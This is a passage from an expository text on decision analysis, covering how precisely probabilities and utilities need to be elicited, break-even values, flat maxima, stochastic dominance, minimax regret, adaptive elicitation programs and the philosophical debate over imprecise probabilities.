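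Experts have similar objections to giving probabilities. Renooij reports that they prefer marking a scale to writing down a number, because a number looks more accurate than they think they can be. Some are also less willing to cooperate because they worry that somebody will check their answers and find them wrong. It helps to explain that rough answers will do for now and that the analyst will later identify the ones worth refining. The Dutch researchers told the physicians this in the first interview.

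Fatigue is another limit. Renooij recommends sessions of no more than an hour, with two interviewers if possible and about three experts. The Dutch interviews lasted two hours.

### The case for rough numbers

Many practitioners would say that these complaints miss the main benefit, which is that people understand a decision better after trying to put numbers on it. Keeney points out that a government may spend several years of staff time on a computer model, after which the person in charge reads the report, thinks for perhaps a week and decides. He suggests spending a few months of that staff time on the decision maker's preferences instead. He argues that even when no decision follows, questions about preferences can show colleagues where they disagree and prompt them to think of new options.

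He also doubts that people need mathematical training to answer well, and suspects that willingness to think hard about the consequences matters more. The blood bank nurse had a liberal arts degree and no scientific training, but she was interested, and he thought the interviews went very smoothly. His view is one analyst's impression, and it seems to conflict with the standard gamble results for people with low numeracy. But the nurse was answering questions about shortages and waste, which she dealt with at work, while those patients had to compare unfamiliar risks of death.

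*Decision Analysis for Practitioners* accepts that real decision makers aren't necessarily rational and suggests that a model can serve as a "transitional object" for exploring the future. The term comes from child psychology, where it means an object, such as a favourite blanket, that helps a small child get used to being apart from its mother. On this view, a decision model can be useful without containing someone's true utilities.

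If that is right, much of the evidence about inaccurate utilities no longer counts against decision analysis, but the reason for following the calculation is lost too. A patient might learn a great deal from discussing how bad moderate pain would be, yet the difference between 0.92 and 0.89 might still give them no reason to choose the drug. The claim that the discussion helps also needs evidence, and so far most of it comes from the people who led the discussions, who are more likely to publish a project that went well than one the client gave up on.

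One of the few direct tests involved the pilots in Keeney's survey. Researchers measured the pilots' utilities for landing conditions, then asked each pilot to choose the better of two situations in 40 pairs. They found the match between the choices and the utilities satisfactory. But even a perfect match would show only that the formula reproduced the pilots' own judgment. To show that analysis improves decisions, researchers would have to find cases where it changed the choice and show that the new choices turned out better.

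A city builds an airport once in a generation, so nobody can run that test on one. A hospital could run it by randomly assigning patients to the usual protocol or to treatment chosen with a network. At the Dutch institute, detecting a rise in good responses from 75 to 85 percent would take about 500 patients, more than six years' worth.

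## How much precision a decision needs

If the surgery patient's true utility for moderate pain is 0.92, she should take the drug, because surgery has an expected utility of 0.89. An error in the utility she reports matters only if it puts her answer below 0.89. If she reports 0.85, the adviser recommends surgery and she loses 0.92 − 0.89 = 0.03. She would lose the same 0.03 by reporting 0.50, and nothing by reporting 0.99.

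On a scale from death to full health, a loss of 0.03 is as bad as an extra 3 percent risk of death. That loss isn't trivial, but it is less than half as large as the error that caused it.

Random errors can do only limited damage to a choice between two options. Suppose one option is better by a margin m, and the patient's answer has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. If Φ(−m/σ) is the chance that the error reverses the recommendation, the average loss is

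m × Φ(−m/σ)

With a σ of 0.13, the typical error estimated earlier from the hip replacement patients' repeated answers, the formula gives:

| Margin between the options | Chance of choosing the wrong one | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 41% | 0.012 |
| 0.10 | 22% | 0.022 |
| 0.20 | 6% | 0.012 |
| 0.40 | 0.1% | 0.0004 |

A wider gap in expected utility between the options increases the loss from choosing the wrong one but makes that mistake less likely. The average loss never exceeds about 0.17σ, or 0.022 here.

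Losses from systematic error have no such limit. Correcting the patient's answers for probability weighting and loss aversion lowered her utility for pain to 0.69 and put surgery ahead by 0.16. If the corrected values are right, she loses 0.16 when her adviser relies on her original answers, about seven times the largest average loss from random error.

### Break-even values

An adviser can find out in advance which errors would matter by calculating the value of each input at which the recommendation changes. In the table below, when a risk changes, the chance of full health is adjusted so that the probabilities still sum to 1.

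| Input | Current value | Value at which surgery equals the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of moderate pain | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Utility of disability | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Risk of death in surgery | 5% | 2% |
| Risk of disability after surgery | 15% | 7.5% |

The adviser can now ask easier questions. The patient doesn't have to state her utility for disability if she is sure it is below 0.80, and the surgeon doesn't have to decide whether the risk of death is 4 or 6 percent if he is sure it is above 2 percent. *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities in the Context of Decision-Making* (Sarin, 1976) showed that an analyst can often identify the preferred option without knowing the probabilities exactly. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* extends the point to utilities. An adviser can ignore the utility of any outcome that can't occur, and can skip a question if the answer wouldn't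 improve the decision enough to justify the effort of getting it.

The break-even values also show which utilities need the most careful estimates. The expected utility formula multiplies an error in an outcome's utility by the probability of that outcome, so an error of 0.13 in the utility of disability changes the value of surgery by only 0.15 × 0.13 ≈ 0.02. The same error in the utility of pain changes the value of the drug by the full 0.13.

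Checking one input at a time can give false reassurance, though. Suppose the utility of disability is really 0.70, the risk of death is 4 percent and the utility of pain is 0.91. None of these changes alone would reverse the recommendation, but together they make surgery worth 0.81 + 0.15 × 0.70 = 0.915, slightly more than the drug.

### The flat maximum

Many decisions require choosing a point on a continuous scale, such as a dose, a budget or a cutoff. In *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) argued that expected value usually changes very little near the best point, a pattern called a flat maximum.

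In one of their examples, a person sees two lights and says which is brighter, earning one cent for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. She should name the first light whenever she thinks the probability that it is brighter exceeds one half. Suppose she uses some other cutoff p, and that over many trials her probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Her average earnings in cents are then

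0.75 − (p − 0.50)²

A cutoff of 0.25 or 0.75 lowers her earnings from 0.75 to about 0.69 cents, a loss of 8 percent. Even choosing a new cutoff at random on every trial would cost her only 11 percent on average. Because the formula squares the error, halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter. The Brier score, described earlier, also squares the error, so small errors have little effect on it too.

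The same mathematics applies to a doctor who treats patients whenever the probability of a disease passes some cutoff. If missing the disease is as bad as treating a healthy person, the cutoff should be 50 percent. A doctor who wrongly considers a missed case three times as bad will use 25 percent. Under the same assumptions as in the experiment with the lights, this threefold error in utilities reduces the expected value by about 8 percent.

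Winterfeldt and Edwards concluded that eliciting exactly the right probabilities and payoffs is unimportant, which they found awkward as decision theorists. They also thought flat maxima might explain how the world keeps working despite so many bad decisions.

But the 8 percent figure depends on the baseline. Someone who ignores the lights and guesses earns 0.50 cents, so looking at them adds at most 0.25 cents, and the wrong cutoff loses a quarter of that gain. With von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, a percentage loss has no fixed meaning because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every utility would make the percentage loss almost zero without changing the decision. For the patient, expressing the loss as an equivalent risk of death is more informative.

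### Large stakes, rare events and many options

Raising every payoff a thousandfold leaves the percentage loss unchanged but makes the absolute loss a thousand times as large. Winterfeldt and Edwards concede that this may be a way to avoid their conclusion, since a 1 percent loss on a billion-dollar decision is still $10 million.

Rare events cause a different problem, because errors in their probabilities are often far too large to stay on the flat part of the curve. Suppose an accident at a chemical plant would cost $1 trillion and has a true probability of 1 in 1,000. Every $10 million the owner spends on safety divides the probability by ten. The owner chooses the budget that minimizes spending plus expected damage, based on the probability he believes.

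| Probability he believes | Safety spending | Spending plus true expected damage | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $43.6 million | $43.7 million | $15.7 million |
| 1 in 500 | $26.6 million | $28.8 million | $0.8 million |
| 1 in 1,000 (correct) | $23.6 million | $28.0 million | None |
| 1 in 2,000 | $20.6 million | $29.3 million | $1.3 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $3.6 million | $438 million | $410 million |

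An error by a factor of two hardly matters in either direction. An error by a factor of 100 costs the owner a lot if he underestimates the risk, and much less if he overestimates it. This favours caution here, but only because safety costs little compared with the damage. The college graduates in the extinction survey gave two answers that differed by a factor of 750,000, so the fact that small errors hardly matter is little reassurance for such risks.

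Imprecision also does more harm when there are many options, because a mediocre option has more chances to look best. Danielson, Ekenberg and Paulsson (2018), in *Utilizing Surrogate Numbers for Probability Elicitation*, measured this with simulated decisions. They generated "true" probabilities, kept only their order, and used standard formulas to turn each ranking back into numbers. For three outcomes, one formula gives 0.52, 0.30 and 0.17. They then checked whether these numbers led to the same choice as the true probabilities.

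With three outcomes per option, that formula found the best of three options 87 percent of the time and the best of 15 options 70 percent of the time. These figures rose to 91 and 79 percent when the simulated decision maker also specified whether each outcome was slightly more, more or much more probable than the next. Random guessing would find the best of 15 options only 7 percent of the time, so even a ranking contains a lot of information.

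The simulations used exact values for the outcomes, so errors in utilities would lower the success rates. Rankings also work badly when one outcome is unlikely. In the surgery example, the formula would raise the estimated risk of death from 5 to 17 percent and lower the calculated expected utility of surgery from 0.89 to 0.70. A patient with a utility of 0.75 for pain would then get the drug and lose 0.14 in expected utility.

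### Simple utility curves

For quantities such as money, an analyst can replace a series of separate utilities with a curve that has one adjustable number. Eliashberg and Hauser (1985), in *A Measurement Error Approach for Modeling Consumer Risk Preference*, worked out how errors in a person's answers affect such a curve and the choices it predicts. In their invented example, a consumer is replacing a heating system and could save between $200 and $1,200 a year. The utility of saving x dollars is

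u(x) = ((x − 200) / 1000)^r

A lower r means more aversion to risk. In one of nine standard gambles, the consumer values a sure $500 as much as a gamble that pays $1,200 with probability 0.55 and $200 otherwise, which implies an r of 0.50. The other answers imply values from 0.46 to 0.56. Eliashberg and Hauser treat each answer as a random draw around the consumer's true r, which they estimate at 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.03.

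The consumer then chooses between oil heating, with a 0.3 chance of saving $1,200, and gas, with a 0.5 chance of saving $600. Either system otherwise saves $200. At an r of 0.50, oil has an expected utility of 0.30 and gas 0.32. Oil is better only if r is above 0.56, which is nearly two standard deviations above 0.50, so under the model the consumer has a 2.7 percent chance of choosing oil. The expected utilities are close, but the answers are consistent enough to distinguish the two options.

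The same error changes the estimate of r more on some questions than on others. If the consumer answered 0.53 instead of 0.55 for a sure $500, the implied r would rise only from 0.50 to 0.53. If the consumer answered 0.93 instead of 0.95 for a sure $1,100, the implied r would rise from 0.49 to 0.69. An analyst who wants to estimate r should therefore avoid sure amounts near the top of the range.

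The model assumes that errors average out around one true value. Eliashberg and Hauser acknowledge that the form of a question can bias all the answers in the same direction, and the experiments comparing elicitation methods found this bias. An analyst can't detect it from nine consistent answers to the same kind of question.

Sometimes an analyst can leave out risk aversion altogether. Kirkwood (2004), in *Approximating Risk Aversion in Decision Analysis Applications*, used simulations to develop guidelines for when expected value is good enough and when a decision calls for a utility function. With the exponential curve that Howard recommended for companies, a gamble is worth roughly

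expected value − variance / (2R)

where R is the company's risk tolerance. For the project with an even chance of gaining $5 million or losing $2 million, an R of $64 million makes the second term about $0.1 million. Halving R would raise it to $0.2 million, and the company should still accept.

For the project ten times as large, the exact formula gives a break-even risk tolerance of about $36 million. That is between the $25 million from Howard's income rule and the $64 million from his sales rule, so the precise curve matters here. The executives can still decide without stating a risk tolerance, by judging whether they would accept an even chance of winning $36 million or losing $18 million.

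### Stochastic dominance

An adviser can sometimes rank two options knowing only that a person prefers more to less. Consider three treatments with different chances of 5, 10 and 20 years of healthy life:

| Treatment | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Treatment A gives a better chance than B of living at least 10 years (0.8 against 0.7) and at least 20 years (0.3 against 0.2). Economists call this *first-order stochastic dominance*. A's expected utility exceeds B's by 0.1 × [u(20) − u(5)], which is positive for anyone who prefers 20 years to 5.

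Between A and C the direction of preference isn't enough, because C has the better chance of 20 years and the worse chance of at least 10. The difference in expected utility is

EU(A) − EU(C) = 0.2 × [u(10) − u(5)] − 0.1 × [u(20) − u(10)]

Suppose each extra year is worth no more to the patient than the one before it. The ten years from 10 to 20 are then worth at most twice as much as the five years from 5 to 10, so the difference can't be negative. A is at least as good as C for every such patient, however quickly the value of later years declines. This is *second-order stochastic dominance*, and it lets an analyst ask one question about the shape of the patient's utility curve instead of eliciting the whole curve.

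Many pairs of options can't be ranked by dominance. Surgery offers the patient a chance of something better than moderate pain and a chance of something worse, so neither surgery nor the drug dominates. A tiny risk of disaster can also rule out dominance. If A had a one-in-a-million chance of immediate death, it would no longer dominate C, because a sufficiently cautious patient might refuse it.

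### Choosing with ranges

The undecided patient described earlier put the utility of pain between 0.85 and 0.95 and that of disability between 0.50 and 0.70. Surgery was therefore worth between 0.875 and 0.905, which lies within the range for pain. Riabacke proposed a method for imprecise answers in which people rank their criteria and indicate roughly how far apart they are, and she and her colleagues used it in two real cases. But when the ranges overlap, the adviser also needs a rule for choosing.

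One rule is to choose the option with the highest minimum expected utility. The minimum is 0.85 for the drug and 0.875 for surgery, so the choice under this rule is surgery.

Another rule, *minimax regret*, is to pick the option that minimizes the most the patient could lose by choosing wrongly. If she takes the drug, the worst case is that pain is worth 0.85 and surgery 0.905, for a regret of 0.055. If she has surgery, the worst case is that pain is worth 0.95 and surgery 0.875, for a regret of 0.075. Minimax regret therefore recommends the drug.

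Both rules are cautious, but they lead to opposite recommendations from the same ranges. An adviser who accepts ranges avoids asking for numbers the patient doesn't have, but must still decide which kind of bad result to guard against.

A further question may make that decision less important. The adviser could ask whether she prefers moderate pain to a gamble with a 0.89 chance of full health and a 0.11 chance of death. If she does, pain is worth at least 0.89, and the drug's largest possible regret falls to 0.015. If she prefers the gamble, pain is worth at most 0.89, and surgery's largest possible regret is also 0.015. Either answer therefore reduces the worst-case regret from 0.055 to 0.015. Asking instead whether disability is worth more than 0.60 would leave it at 0.055 if she said yes and reduce it only to 0.04 if she said no.

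### Letting the decision choose the questions

Computer scientists have automated this approach. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) applied it to pregnant women deciding whether to have a prenatal test for Down's syndrome and what to do about the result. Both available tests raise the risk of miscarriage. The model had 108 outcomes, so measuring every utility separately, with seven choices per outcome, would take more than 700 choices.

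The program starts with a probability distribution for the woman's utilities, based on other women's answers. It finds the plan that is best on average under that distribution and estimates how much she would lose, on average, by following that plan instead of the one that is best for her. If the loss is too large, the program asks her the question whose answer should improve the decision most, updates the distribution and repeats.

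If only one outcome's utility varies, each plan's expected utility is a straight line when plotted against that utility. Chajewska and colleagues proved that the most valuable question about that outcome is always at a break-even value, where two of these lines cross. So although a question could use any outcome and any probability from 0 to 1, only the break-even values for each outcome need to be considered.

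The program was tested on the recorded utilities of 51 women, and the starting distribution was always estimated without using data from the women being tested. The ranges in the table cover mothers of different ages.

| | Looser stopping rule | Stricter stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3 to 3.9 | 5.9 to 9.0 |
| Most questions for any woman | 16 | 16 |
| Average loss in utility | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.001 to 0.015 |
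| Largest loss for any woman | 0.28 | 0.087 |

Each question required a single choice, not a full search for a point of indifference. The probability offered was usually far from the woman's own point of indifference, by 0.41 for the first question and 0.21 on average, so most questions should have been easy to answer. But the largest loss under the looser rule shows that a program relying on other people's utilities can give bad advice to a woman with unusual preferences if it stops before detecting how hers differ.

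In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, Wang and Boutilier describe a program that keeps every utility function consistent with the answers so far and recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret. This guarantees that the loss is no larger than a stated amount, without relying on other people's utilities to choose the recommendation. The program does use a probability distribution over utility functions to choose its questions, and it asks the question that should reduce this limit most on average.

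In one test, a program questioned simulated users who had to choose among 27 ways of bidding for three goods, with eight possible outcomes. The average loss was under 0.10 after five questions and close to zero within 20. The guaranteed upper limit on the loss fell more slowly, taking 20 questions to drop below 0.10 and 40 to reach about 0.04. A harder test had 20 flights and 64 outcomes. When the users had similar utilities and the program started with a very rough approximation of how those utilities were distributed, it found the best flight within four questions in every run.

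Choosing the question with the best worst-case improvement worked poorly. This version stopped after at most five questions, with an average loss of 0.3, because it often found no question for which both possible answers would help. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues apply minimax regret to products with many possible configurations, where constraints determine which combinations are feasible, in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*.

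Both programs treat every answer as true. If the patient's utility for pain is 0.92 and her answers have a typical error of 0.13, she has a 41 percent chance of answering the question about the 0.11 risk of death incorrectly. After a wrong answer, the program would permanently rule out her true utility, recommend surgery and report a maximum regret of 0.015, although she would actually lose 0.03. Asking fewer questions saves time but leaves fewer chances to notice contradictory answers.

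### Should a rational person have exact probabilities?

These methods treat a range as a gap in the adviser's knowledge. Some philosophers and statisticians think that a range can also be a complete and rational description of what a person believes. Isaac Levi argued in the 1970s that a person's beliefs may correspond to a set of probability functions. On his view, she may choose any option that has the highest expected utility under at least one function in the set, unless it fails a further test, such as security against bad results.

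The statistician Peter Walley developed a similar theory in terms of prices. Someone might pay up to 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and sell the same ticket only for 60 cents or more. Between those prices she would neither buy nor sell. If she had an exact probability for rain, the two prices would be the same.

James Joyce, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, defends ranges because an exact probability can suggest knowledge that a person lacks. A probability of 0.50 for heads seems right for a coin she knows is fair, but not for a coin whose bias is completely unknown. Defenders of exact probabilities reply that she can give both coins 0.50 and still treat them differently, because ten heads in a row should change her view of the unknown coin much more. But to do that, she needs an exact distribution over the possible biases. If she treats every bias as equally likely,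 she must also believe that every number of heads in 100 tosses, from 0 to 100, is equally likely, and she has no evidence for that either.

Adam Elga made the best-known case against ranges in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). Suppose someone's probability for a hypothesis H runs from 10 to 80 percent, and she knows that she will be offered two bets, one straight after the other:

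| | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |

Taking both bets wins $5 for certain, so refusing both seems irrational. A person with an exact probability who cares only about expected money would always take at least one, because bet A is favourable if her probability is below 60 percent and bet B is favourable if it is above 40 percent. For the person with the range, bet A's expected value runs from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5, and bet B's from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. If having a range permits her to refuse any bet whose expected value could be negative, she may refuse A and then B. Elga argues that no plausible rule for choosing with ranges forbids refusing both.

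One reply is that she should plan ahead. Suppose she judges each option by its lowest expected value. If she has accepted A, then accepting B guarantees her $5, which is better than keeping A alone. If she has refused A, she will refuse B and get nothing. She can foresee this when A is offered, so she accepts A and then B, and gets the sure gain without narrowing her range.

Planning helps less under a permissive rule like Levi's, which may allow her to refuse each bet when it arrives. A defender of the rule could also forbid her to complete a sequence of choices that is worse than another she could have made. Elga objects that this makes the past matter in the wrong way. Once she has refused A, bet B offers her exactly what it would offer someone who had never heard of A, so it would be odd if only she had to accept it. The same objection applies to the undecided patient, who avoided swapping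 her way to a worse operation by remembering which options she had given up.

Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele argued in 2014 that Elga's standards for a rational sequence of choices are too strong, and that people with imprecise probabilities can choose sensibly without meeting them. Another response to Elga is to act on the midpoint of the range, 45 percent in this case, which makes both bets favourable. But someone who always does this chooses exactly as if she had a single probability.

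Elga's argument gives people a reason to want exact probabilities, but no way to find them. The undecided patient has the same problem with her utilities, because any exact numbers within her ranges would make her choices consistent, whether those numbers favoured surgery or the drug.
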